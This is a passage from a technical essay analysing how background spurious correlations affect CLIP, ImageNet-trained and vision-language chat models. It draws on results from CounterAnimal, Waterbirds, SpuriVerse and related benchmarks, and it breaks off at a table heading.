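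Captions on web pages also serve purposes other than describing a scene. A shop selling a polar bear print, for example, has good reason to mention the frame size but not the ice behind the bear. Knowing Machines' *models all the way*, an essay about LAION-5B, argues that commercial interests shaped the dataset and that it reflects how search engines represent the world more than how people see it.

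*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) estimates that about 15% of the words in LAION-2B captions also appear as printed text in the images, or up to 30% counting near matches. The word "snow" in a caption may therefore come from the text on a book cover that shows no snow.

Two words can also appear together in captions when the images don't show both objects. One of Qu and Xie's generated scenes is a chicken pot pie on top of a colorful chart. Captions probably pair "pie" with "chart" often, but mostly because of pie charts rather than pictures of food.

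Animal names cause a further difficulty because Qu and Xie count single words. They reduce each ImageNet class to the last word of its name, so "king charles spaniel" becomes "spaniel". By the same rule, CounterAnimal's king snake, water snake, garter snake and hognose snake would all become "snake", and the polar bear, brown bear and American black bear would all become "bear". This would combine captions for animals that live in different places. Counting full names would solve this, but would leave far fewer captions for the rarer animals.

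Captions do have one advantage for studying CLIP, because a background named in the caption may affect training differently from one that is only visible in the picture. Counting words in captions finds only the named backgrounds, and most captions for pictures of polar bears on snow don't mention the snow.

### Test sets that start from counts

Qu and Xie present their results as support for CounterAnimal, and the two studies complement each other. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from real photos but chose the backgrounds by a model's accuracy. Qu and Xie chose word pairs by their frequency in the training captions but used generated or edited pictures. No published test set appears to use real photos of animal-background pairs chosen because they are rare in LAION.

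CountBench is a test set taken directly from LAION, but it tests counting. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) built it by automatically searching LAION-400M for captions that state a number of objects, such as a set of six tablespoons, and then checking the results by hand. The paper trained its models on other data to avoid testing them on training images. A background test with photos from LAION would have to exclude CLIP models trained on LAION, the most useful ones to test. The photos would need to come from elsewhere, as CounterAnimal's do.

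Such a test set could be built from existing material. Researchers could use captions to draw a random sample of LAION images for each animal, label the backgrounds by hand, and then look for iNaturalist photos of the animal on its common and rare backgrounds. No model's accuracy would influence the choice of backgrounds, so the groups could be called "common" and "uncommon". The labelling would take a lot of work, though, because small samples can miss rare backgrounds. If 2% of an animal's photos show a particular background, a sample of 100 would contain two on average, and none about 13% of the time.

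## How CLIP models score and what reduces the drop

Wang and colleagues ran 28 CLIP models on CounterAnimal. All of them lost accuracy on the hard backgrounds, including models that share neither a backbone nor training data with the selecting model. The drops ranged from 6.56 to 30.18 points, and the selecting model had the largest.

### Scoring rules

By default, the models choose among all 1,000 ImageNet names, and Wang and colleagues average the accuracies over the 45 animals. They also report two variants. If every photo counts equally, the drop is larger for all 28 models (21.14 points instead of 15.96 for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B). If a photo counts as correct whenever the right name is among the model's five best matches, the same model's drop is only 3.48 points. So on a hard background, this model usually still ranks the right name near the top, but it ranks a few other names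 higher.

Testing chat models on 1,000 names is slow, so Wang and colleagues made a shorter list of 20 for each animal, choosing the names whose vectors are closest, on average, to the animal's photos according to the selecting model. The shorter list hardly changes the CLIP results. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B scores 82.23% and 66.27% with 1,000 names and 83.81% and 67.68% with 20, so most of its wrong answers come from the same few names.

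The table gives five of the results with 1,000 names.

| Backbone | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |

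Wang and colleagues conclude that larger backbones and better-filtered data reduce the drop, while more training data alone does little.

### Larger backbones

Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 24.20 points for ViT-B/32 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. ViT-G/14 is an exception, with a slightly larger drop than the smaller ViT-H/14 (13.49 against 12.61). OpenAI's models follow the same trend. For those with a ResNet image encoder, the drop shrinks from 23.32 points for the smallest to 13.48 for the largest.

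These backbones also differ in patch size. ViT-B/16 is the same size as ViT-B/32 but divides the picture into patches half as wide, so it has four times as many. With LAION-2B, the drop is 24.20 points for ViT-B/32 and 20.00 points for ViT-B/16.

Higher image resolution also reduces the drop. A ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, a strictly filtered collection, has a drop of 9.42 points at the standard resolution. The version that takes images 384 pixels wide has a drop of 6.56 points, the smallest of the 28 models. Finer detail would help most with small or partly hidden animals, so if the hard groups contain more of these, part of the improvement is unrelated to the background.

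### More data

LAION-2B has almost six times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M, but training on it instead reduces the drop only from 20.94 to 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.59 to 15.96 points for ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues leave LAION-400M out of their comparison of data sizes because they used a model trained on it to select the backgrounds. That selection probably inflates the drops of other LAION-400M models, so the true benefit of the extra data may be even smaller. They write on their project page that "collecting more data alone cannot rectify much bias".

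The source of the training data seems to matter more than its size. OpenAI's private dataset is the size of LAION-400M, yet models trained on it have smaller drops than those trained on LAION-2B. The OpenAI models drop 16.52 points for ViT-B/16 and 15.10 for ViT-L/14.

The conclusion about data size applies to collections that are already very large. OpenCLIP, the open-source project that supplied most of the models, also offers a ViT-B/16 trained on a 140-million-pair subset of DataComp-1B. It scores 65.80% and 44.14%, a drop of 21.66 points. The same backbone trained on the full collection scores 80.36% and 64.24%, a drop of 16.12 points. Judging by the names of the saved models, the second also trained for longer, so the extra pairs may not account for the whole difference.

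### Better-filtered data

DataComp-1B and the DFN (Data Filtering Networks) collections also consist of image-text pairs from the web, but they are more strictly filtered than LAION. With a ViT-L/14, the drop is 15.96 points for LAION-2B, 10.22 for DFN-2B and 9.39 for DataComp-1B. With a ViT-B/16, the drops are 20.00, 14.42 and 16.12 points, so the other two datasets differ less from LAION-2B.

Stricter filtering could reduce the drop by removing some of the correlation between animals and backgrounds, or by giving the model clearer examples of each animal, which would improve accuracy on every background. Wang and colleagues counted backgrounds only in LAION, so there are no counts to show whether DataComp-1B has more polar bears on grass. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B made about 40% fewer errors than the one trained on LAION-2B in both the easy and hard groups. This suggests that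 the filtering did not mainly weaken the background correlation, because that should have improved the hard group more.

### The ratio of error rates

Comparing error rates instead of accuracies brings out this pattern:

error ratio = (100 − hard accuracy) / (100 − easy accuracy)

The selecting model mislabels 32.87% of the easy photos and 63.05% of the hard ones, an error ratio of 1.92. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B mislabels 10.71% and 20.10%, a ratio of 1.88. It makes about a third as many errors as the selecting model, but changing the background still nearly doubles them. The ratio for ViT-bigG/14 is 1.85.

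The drop depends on both the error ratio and the easy error rate:

drop = (error ratio − 1) × easy error rate

The drop is 0.918 × 32.87 = 30.18 points for the selecting model and 0.877 × 10.71 = 9.39 points for the DataComp-1B model. Almost all of the difference comes from the DataComp-1B model's lower easy error rate. Across the 28 models, the ratio of hard to easy error stays between 1.54 and 2.11 and doesn't fall steadily as accuracy improves. The ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B has the highest ratio but one of the smaller drops.

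The drop is the number of extra photos per hundred that a model will mislabel on hard backgrounds, which is what someone using the model to sort wildlife photos needs to know. The error ratio is the factor by which the change of background multiplies the model's errors. If a new model makes half as many errors as an old one in both groups, the drop halves and the ratio stays the same.

The ratio also has a weakness, because it can't be large for a model that mislabels many of the easy photos. A model that mislabels 60% of them can have a ratio of at most 100/60, or 1.67. This may make weak models look better than they are and could hide a real improvement among the stronger ones.

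The odds ratio avoids this limit. The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and the odds ratio is the odds in the hard group divided by the odds in the easy group. On the logit scale used for effective robustness, the gap between the two groups is the logarithm of this ratio. The table gives all three measures for the comparisons above.

| Change | Drop (points) | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
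|---|---|---|---|
| Larger backbone: ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, both on LAION-2B | 20.00 → 10.61 | 1.75 → 1.85 | 2.40 → 2.11 |
| More data: LAION-400M to LAION-2B, both ViT-L/14 | 17.59 → 15.96 | 1.92 → 1.90 | 2.45 → 2.36 |
| Stricter filtering: LAION-2B to DataComp-1B, both ViT-L/14 | 15.96 → 9.39 | 1.90 → 1.88 | 2.36 → 2.10 |
| Stricter filtering: LAION-2B to DFN-2B, both ViT-L/14 | 15.96 → 10.22 | 1.90 → 2.11 | 2.36 → 2.37 |

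Using a much larger backbone or training on DataComp-1B reduces the drop by around 40% or more, but it reduces the effect of the background, as measured by the odds ratio, by only about an eighth. Training on DFN-2B cuts the drop by a third and leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Wang and colleagues also checked their conclusions with effective robustness and found that larger backbones and better data still helped much more than extra data.

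The three claims hold for the drop, but they are weaker as claims about how much a model relies on backgrounds, because most of the improvement comes from recognising the animals better on all backgrounds.

### Differences between animals

The averages combine large changes in both directions. From the ViT-B/16 to the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, the drop shrank for 26 animals and grew for 19. The table shows some of the largest changes.

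| Animal | Hard background | ViT-B/16: easy / hard (%) | ViT-L/14: easy / hard (%) | Change in drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water snake | ground | 82.12 / 13.50 | 88.08 / 50.92 | −31.46 |
| Flamingo | sky | 65.48 / 27.72 | 91.37 / 82.18 | −28.57 |
| Garter snake | earth | 61.54 / 22.09 | 85.90 / 18.47 | +27.97 |
| Mink | water | 22.08 / 3.92 | 72.73 / 24.51 | +30.06 |
| Echidna | tree | 5.60 / 1.81 | 43.20 / 8.60 | +30.81 |

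A small drop can mean little if the model had little accuracy to lose. The ViT-B/16, for example, recognised very few mink or echidnas on any background. The ViT-L/14 has learned to recognise mink, at least on grass, and its larger drop comes with better accuracy on both backgrounds. In the extreme case, a ViT-B/32 trained on only 1.4 million DataComp pairs gets almost nothing right in either group, and the paper lists its drop as 0.01 points.

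Garter snakes are different because the larger model did much better on the easy photos but worse on the hard ones. The larger model may rely more on grass, but the photos on bare earth may also look more like another kind of snake.

Some hard backgrounds remain difficult even for the larger model. It recognises 69% of whiptail lizards on earth but only 13% of those held in a hand, and only 15% of dung beetles held in a hand. Both models recognise beavers more often on the hard background than on the easy one. Wang and colleagues attribute such reversals to their selection procedure fitting the selecting model too closely.

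### Chat models that use CLIP encoders

Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two chat models that connect a CLIP image encoder to a language model. They asked each one "What is the main object in the image?", calculated the probability of the answer "A [name]" for each of the 20 candidate names, and counted the most probable name as the model's answer. Accuracy fell when they asked for a detailed description instead, and fell much further when they asked about each animal separately, because the models often answered yes for animals that weren't in the picture.

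The paper's main comparison of the two chat models with CLIP models labels every row as a 20-name result, but its CLIP rows repeat the scores for 1,000 names. The CLIP rows below use the 20-name scores from the appendix. The last column is the drop divided by the easy accuracy, or the share of correct answers lost on the hard backgrounds.

| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Correct answers lost |
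|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.99 | 39.73 | 8.26 | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.06 | 30.09 | 9.97 | 25% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 83.81 | 67.68 | 16.13 | 19% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 86.38 | 72.12 | 14.26 | 17% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336, OpenAI | 87.56 | 75.16 | 12.40 | 14% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 90.13 | 80.46 | 9.67 | 11% |

The chat models have smaller drops than most of the CLIP models, but they get about half as many photos right. As a share of the correct answers they start with, MiniGPT-4 loses about as much as OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and LLaVA-1.5 loses more than any CLIP model in the table.

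LLaVA-1.5 takes its image vectors from OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336, so the two can be compared directly. LLaVA-1.5 gets 40.06% of the easy photos right and CLIP gets 87.56%, a ratio of 46%. At the same ratio on the hard photos, LLaVA-1.5 would score 34.4%, a drop of 5.7 points, but its actual drop is almost 10. The language model therefore doesn't seem to correct for the background and may make the problem slightly worse.

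The test may also underestimate both chat models. Picking the most probable name favors names to which the language model assigns a high probability regardless of the picture. LLaVA-1.5 might well accurately describe a photo as "a snake on the ground", but only the exact ImageNet class counts as correct.

### Newer models

Scores for newer encoders on CounterAnimal are scarce. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a CLIP ViT-L/14 and got a drop of 15.0 points, almost the same as the 15.10 Wang and colleagues report for OpenAI's model. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a later version of CLIP that takes a mask marking the part of the picture to focus on. With the mask covering the whole picture, its score fell 17.0 points, from 79.0% to 62.0%, so it did no better than the original.

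Two studies from 2026 use the photos for other purposes, so their results can't be compared directly with the zero-shot scores. *SwordBench* includes SigLIP and DINOv2, two newer image encoders, but it measures how well methods can find and remove a background's contribution to the image vectors. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* trains models to tell two animals apart, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000 names.

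For recent chat models, the closest evidence comes from tests that cover more than backgrounds. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built one from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. GPT-4o had answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrongly. Yang and colleagues narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They asked GPT-4o which of its errors a spurious feature could explain, which left 1,717.
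2. People checked those and kept 194.
3. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. The researchers kept the question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max).

The 124 remaining questions make up SpuriVerse. In one, the water leads the model to answer that a person near a lake is wet. Background context is only one of six categories. The two largest are cases where the most eye-catching object misleads the model (37%) and cases where two objects usually appear together (33%).

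Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original 124 pictures. Accuracy ranged from 15% to 38%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

Scores below chance mean that the misleading feature pulls models towards one particular wrong answer. But the selection exaggerates the gap, much as it does in CounterAnimal, because the set contains only questions that GPT-4o got wrong, while the ordinary questions are a random sample that includes many easy ones. GPT-4o scores only 15%. Scores for models not used in the selection are more informative, such as 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% for OpenAI's o3.

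Warning the model helps somewhat. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o that the picture might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them before answering, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16% to 42%. Asking it to reason step by step without the warning raised accuracy only to 25%.

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) helped more. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, on the generated pictures for 70% of the questions and tested it on original pictures that it hadn't seen. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. But the test covered only about 25 questions, and performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that models get some of their ordinary accuracy from such shortcuts. This is plausible because the shortcuts are often right, as when a model assumes that a person by a lake is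 wet.

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) tests whether changing the context leads chat models to report objects that aren't there. Its results suggest that models can improve on general benchmarks without becoming less susceptible to spurious correlations. It reports that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be more susceptible than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT, and attributes this to the newer models' larger training sets. That would fit the small effect of data size on CounterAnimal. But the models differ in much more than the amount of data, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best score on one of the benchmark's measures of susceptibility.

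The models in these chat tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced many of them. Running current models on CounterAnimal would take little work, since it has only 13,100 photos and they are public. But they have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

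## CLIP and ImageNet-trained models compared, here and on Waterbirds

Wang and colleagues also ran 15 ImageNet-trained models, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt-L (2022), on CounterAnimal. All 15 lost accuracy on the hard backgrounds, with drops of 7.65 to 20.31 points.

### The same backbone with two kinds of training

The drop is 9.99 points for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, 16.52 for the same backbone trained as a CLIP model on OpenAI's data, and 20.94 for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The table gives the drops for the five backbones that appear in both groups of models.

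| Backbone | ImageNet | OpenAI | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.99 | 16.52 | 20.94 | 20.00 | 16.12 | 14.42 |
| ViT-B/32 | 15.48 | 23.51 | 30.18 | 24.20 | 22.22 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 15.37 | 23.32 | – | – | – | – |
| ResNet-101 | 13.57 | 19.12 | – | – | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8.07 | – | 23.08 | – | – | – |

The ImageNet-trained model has the smallest drop in every row, which Wang and colleagues call surprising. They claim in their abstract that CounterAnimal's spurious features have limited influence on ImageNet-trained models. This fits ConvNeXt-L better than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which loses 15.37 points, about as many as OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 (15.10).

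Models with the same backbone can differ a lot in how well they recognise the animals. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 gets 84.97% of the easy photos right, while the OpenAI and LAION-400M CLIP versions get about 73%. This lead is unsurprising, because ImageNet-trained models are trained only to tell these 1,000 classes apart. More accurate models tend to have smaller drops, so part of the difference in the table comes from this lead rather than from backgrounds.

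### Models with equal easy accuracy

A fairer test compares an ImageNet-trained model with a CLIP model that does equally well on the easy photos. If one model relies more on the background, it should do worse on the hard photos. The table shows six such pairs. The last column is the ImageNet-trained model's accuracy on the hard photos minus the CLIP model's.

| ImageNet-trained model | Easy / hard (%) | CLIP model | Easy / hard (%) | ImageNet lead on hard (points) |
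|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 73.37 / 56.12 | ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.08 / 56.56 | −0.44 |
| ViT-B/32 | 79.84 / 64.36 | ResNet-50×64, OpenAI | 80.25 / 66.77 | −2.41 |
| ViT-L/32 | 81.23 / 67.54 | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.90 / 63.31 | +4.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.97 / 74.98 | ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.03 / 70.61 | +4.37 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 88.27 / 79.97 | ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 88.55 / 79.13 | +0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 89.12 / 81.47 | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.29 / 79.90 | +1.57 |

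The fourth row is the cleanest comparison, because the two models share a backbone and are almost equally accurate on the easy photos. The ImageNet-trained model is 4.37 points more accurate on the hard photos. The first row shows that the drop alone can be misleading. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has a much larger drop than the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, but a slightly smaller one than VGG-11, an ImageNet-trained network from 2014 that matches the OpenAI model's accuracy on the easy photos.

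Six pairs could be a lucky or unlucky choice, so it helps to use all the models. Effective robustness compares each model with a line fitted through ImageNet-trained ones, and the same can be done here with the easy photos as the ordinary test set and the hard photos as the shifted one. Fitting the 15 ImageNet-trained models gives

logit(hard) = 1.145 × logit(easy) − 0.945

This line predicts the hard accuracy of each of the 15 ImageNet-trained models to within 2 points. Of the 28 CLIP models, 23 fall below it. Excluding the model used for selection, which falls almost 10 points below the line, the CLIP models average 2.2 points below it. The ImageNet-trained models keep a lead at equal accuracy, but it is much smaller than the differences of 4 to 15 points between the drops in the table of matched backbones.

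A CLIP model, the ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B with images 384 pixels wide, has the smallest drop in the paper, at 6.56 points. The best ImageNet-trained model, ConvNeXt-L, has a drop of 7.65 points. The CLIP model is also more accurate on both groups (90.23% and 83.67%) and lies slightly above the fitted line. Although it had far more training data than any ImageNet-trained model and receives larger images than CLIP models usually do, its result shows that ImageNet training does not always give smaller drops than CLIP training.

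Wang and colleagues give no error bars, reasoning that nothing in their tests is random. But the photos are a sample, and other photos of the same animals would give slightly different scores. With 5,926 hard photos, the choice of photos could easily produce a difference of about a point between two models, so the differences of 0.84 and −0.44 points in the table are effectively ties.

Scoring the photos differently doesn't change the results much. ConvNeXt-L leads the DataComp-1B model on the hard photos by 1.06 points if every photo counts equally, and by 2.21 points with the list of 20 names. The ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet leads its DFN-2B counterpart by 3.67 and 4.75 points under the same two rules.

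### Comparing with 80 prompts instead of one

Changing the prompt has a larger effect. All the CLIP scores above use "A photo of [label].", the same prompt the selecting model used to choose the backgrounds. OpenAI usually puts each class name into 80 different sentences and averages the 80 text vectors. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test this way, accuracy rose for most CLIP models, especially on the hard photos.

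| CLIP model | Easy / hard, one prompt (%) | Easy / hard, 80 prompts (%) | ImageNet-trained match | ImageNet lead on hard: one prompt → 80 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.03 / 70.61 | 85.20 / 74.33 | ViT-B/16 | 4.37 → 0.65 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.29 / 79.90 | 89.56 / 81.21 | ConvNeXt-L | 1.57 → 0.26 |

Both leads shrink to less than a point. Measured against the fitted line, the 27 CLIP models no longer fall short on average, partly because the weakest models offset the others. Among CLIP models that get more than 80% of the easy photos right, the shortfall is 2.5 points with one prompt and 0.8 points with 80 prompts.

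Wang and colleagues say their main conclusion still holds because ImageNet-trained models generally have better accuracy and smaller drops. That is true when the backbones match: the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 drops 9.99 points, while the CLIP versions drop between 10.87 and 18.18 with 80 prompts. But little of the lead remains once the models are also equally accurate on the easy photos. Wang and colleagues suggest that their selection mainly overfitted the single prompt. Photos that CLIP misclassified because of that prompt's wording would have lowered accuracy on the background that became the hard one, and averaging over better wordings recovers some of them. ImageNet-trained models don't use prompts, so neither the original wording nor the added ones could affect their accuracy.

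On CounterAnimal, the ranking depends on what is held equal. ImageNet-trained models do better than CLIP models with the same backbone. Among models with equal accuracy on the easy photos, ImageNet-trained models lead by about 2 points with the original prompt and by less than a point, if at all, with 80 prompts. Both comparisons rely on photos selected using a CLIP model's errors, which is likely to favour ImageNet-trained models.

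### CLIP's earlier lead on the ImageNet variants

These results surprised people because CLIP had done much better than ImageNet-trained models in Radford and colleagues' tests on shifted versions of ImageNet. The best-known of these versions are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

Many researchers took CLIP's scores to mean it had largely solved the problem of unfamiliar pictures, and a series of papers tried to explain why. Wang and colleagues accept that CLIP leads on these test sets but dispute that it relies less on spurious features in general. They call the impression that CLIP resolves spurious correlations an illusion caused by unsuitable tests.

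The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. CLIP's web data includes many drawings, paintings and cartoons, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photos. This gives CLIP models an advantage on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but not on CounterAnimal, which contains only wildlife photos. Unlike CounterAnimal, none of the four sets compares the same kind of animal on two backgrounds. A model could recognise a sketch of a polar bear far better than other models do and still rely on snow to recognise one in a photo.

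ImageNet-A is closest to CounterAnimal in design, but it was selected against the opposite kind of model. It consists of photos that an ImageNet-trained model got wrong, which gives CLIP an advantage, whereas CounterAnimal uses the backgrounds on which a CLIP model did worst.

### Zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds

Waterbirds, a set of cut-out birds pasted onto land and water scenes, is a useful second test because nobody used a CLIP model to choose its pictures. CLIP does worse there than its record on the ImageNet variants would suggest. In published zero-shot results, its worst-group accuracy is usually below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two labels.

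In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three CLIP models, along with ALIGN, which Google trained on 1.8 billion image-text pairs, and AltCLIP, a CLIP model with a different text encoder. They tried four ways of prompting: a basic zero-shot prompt, an average of the results of 80 prompts, a single prompt drawn at random from the 80 (averaged over three runs), and their own method, which picks for each picture the prompt that gives the widest gap between the class scores. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in percent.

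| Model | Basic prompt | 80 prompts | One random prompt | Prompt chosen for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 41.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5 | 23.5 | 34.2 | 46.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| ALIGN | 50.0 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| AltCLIP | 37.2 | 29.6 | 34.1 | 42.6 |

No figure in the table exceeds 50%, and changing only the prompt can nearly double a model's score, as it does for ViT-B/32. Average accuracy does not reflect this. With 80 prompts, ViT-B/32 classifies 92.7% of all the pictures correctly but only 23.5% of those in its worst group.

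The CLIP models also rank differently on Waterbirds than on CounterAnimal. With the basic prompt on Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 has the highest worst-group accuracy of the three CLIP models, and ViT-L/14 does no better than the much smaller ViT-B/32. On CounterAnimal, OpenAI's ResNet-50 has the fourth-largest drop of the 28 models, and larger backbones clearly help.

### Why the zero-shot figures differ so much

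Some studies report figures very different from those of Ye and colleagues, partly because their tests differ. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) tested a CLIP model they had trained themselves, giving it three labels to choose from instead of two and enlarging the pictures to 448 pixels. It recognised 80.2% of the waterbirds on water but only 48.1% of those on land, and 71.7% of the landbirds on land but only 38.8% of those on water, its worst group. They also modified the model to use the strongest signal from any part of the picture instead of a single summary of the whole. The modified model's worst group was waterbirds on land, at 74.9%. Both models were trained on image-text pairs and tested zero-shot.

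Results are more consistent when the backbone is the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, report 41.6% for a zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50, close to the 41.0% that Ye and colleagues found with the basic prompt.

Prompts matter so much because the task has only two labels. CLIP picks the label more similar to the picture, so any wording that slightly raises the similarity of "waterbird" for every picture will move some pictures to that label. This raises accuracy on one group and lowers it on another, even if the background affects CLIP as much as before.

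An invented example shows the effect. CLIP classifies a picture as "waterbird" if its similarity to the "waterbird" prompt minus its similarity to the "landbird" prompt is positive. Suppose this difference is normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a water background raises it by 0.020 for both kinds of bird. With wording A, the group means are +0.018 for waterbirds on water, −0.002 for waterbirds on land, −0.006 for landbirds on water and −0.026 for landbirds on land. Wording B adds 0.004 to every difference.

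| Wording | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 42% | 73% | over 99% | 42% |
| B | 99% | 58% | 58% | 99% | 58% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 42% to 58%, but the background still shifts the difference by exactly 0.020. A higher zero-shot score on Waterbirds therefore doesn't prove that a model or prompt relies less on the background. The accuracies of all four groups are more informative. In Ranasinghe and colleagues' test, for example, the wrong background lowered the CLIP model's accuracy by about 32 points for waterbirds and 33 for landbirds, which is good evidence that the background mattered for both.

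### After training on Waterbirds

Comparing those zero-shot figures with an ImageNet-trained model's score on Waterbirds would be unfair. ImageNet has no "waterbird" class, so researchers normally take an ImageNet-trained network and train it further on the Waterbirds training pictures. The network then learns both the task and the planted link between birds and backgrounds, while a zero-shot CLIP model gets no such training. Ranasinghe and colleagues also warn that this difference makes the raw accuracies hard to compare.

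Liu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they report both kinds of use and build all their models on a ResNet-50. They also use a harder version, Waterbirds-100%, in which every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the two versions.

| ResNet-50 model | Waterbirds (%) | Waterbirds-100% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 41.6 | 47.9 |
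| CLIP, trained further on Waterbirds | 70.2 | 48.8 |
| Ordinary network, trained on Waterbirds | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 46.4 ± 6.9 |
| Best method that uses group labels | 89.7 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary network, trained and tested on birds without backgrounds | 85.6 | 83.0 |

Whether the trained network or zero-shot CLIP (the first and third rows) scores higher depends on the version of Waterbirds. On standard Waterbirds, the trained network beats zero-shot CLIP by 23 points. On Waterbirds-100%, where every training picture shows a bird on its usual background, zero-shot CLIP is ahead by 1.5 points, well within the variation between training runs. The trained network does better only when its training set includes at least a few birds on the unusual background.

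After further training on the same pictures, CLIP scores 5.3 points higher than the ordinary network on standard Waterbirds and 2.4 points higher on Waterbirds-100%. The 2.4-point difference is too small to be meaningful, given the spread of ±6.9. If the ordinary network started from ImageNet weights, as is common and as Sagawa and colleagues' network did, the 5.3-point difference is modest evidence that CLIP is the better starting point. But that difference comes from one backbone, and Liu and colleagues give no range for the CLIP figure.

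The training method matters far more than which of the two starting points is used. Methods that use group labels, which mark each training picture with its combination of bird and background, reach 89.7% on standard Waterbirds, compared with 85.6% for a network that never sees a background. Liu and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned some of these methods too closely to the test.

The Waterbirds results therefore show neither a general lead for CLIP nor the lead that ImageNet-trained models have on CounterAnimal. The two kinds of model can't be compared on Waterbirds without further training, because ImageNet-trained models can't do the task that way. After the same further training, CLIP is slightly ahead on the standard version and level with ImageNet-trained models on the harder one. A more direct test would freeze both kinds of image encoder, train the same simple classifier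 on top of each with the same Waterbirds pictures, and compare their accuracy on all four groups.

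## How the model that picks the split affects the ranking

Wang and colleagues built a second version of their test set, CounterAnimal-I, to check their procedure. They repeated the steps with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the selecting model instead of CLIP ViT-B/32. On CounterAnimal-I, ImageNet-trained models lose more accuracy on the hard backgrounds than CLIP models do.

### Which backgrounds change

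Wang and colleagues list the backgrounds of nine animals in both versions.

| Animal | Easy, CounterAnimal | Easy, CounterAnimal-I | Hard, CounterAnimal | Hard, CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | ground | ground | water | rock |
| Brambling | grass | grass | sky | water |
| Bulbul | sky | sky | tree | grass |
| Vulture | sky | sky | tree | tree |
| Box turtle | grass | grass | earth | water |
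| Common iguana | earth | earth | shrub | shrub |
| Whiptail lizard | earth | water | human | shrub |
| Agama | rock | rock | tree | grass |
| Crocodile | earth | earth | grass | tree |

The CounterAnimal paper concludes that different selecting models capture "very different spurious features", but this is true only of the hard backgrounds. Changing the selecting model changes the easy background for only one of the nine animals, the whiptail lizard. The hard background changes for seven animals, or for six if the bulbul's is really grass, as the full CounterAnimal class list has it.

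Both models used to pick the split therefore did best on ostriches on the ground but differed on whether water or rock was worst. If an animal has several unusual backgrounds that are about equally hard, a few photos can determine which one ranks last.

The easy backgrounds for the other animals may differ more between the two sets. The CLIP ViT-B/32 gets 67.13% of the easy photos right on CounterAnimal and 57.32% on CounterAnimal-I, which would be a large gap if nearly all the easy backgrounds were the same. The sets may also contain different animals, since a class stays in only if the selecting model's accuracy varies enough between backgrounds.

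### The drops on both versions

The table compares the drops, in percentage points.

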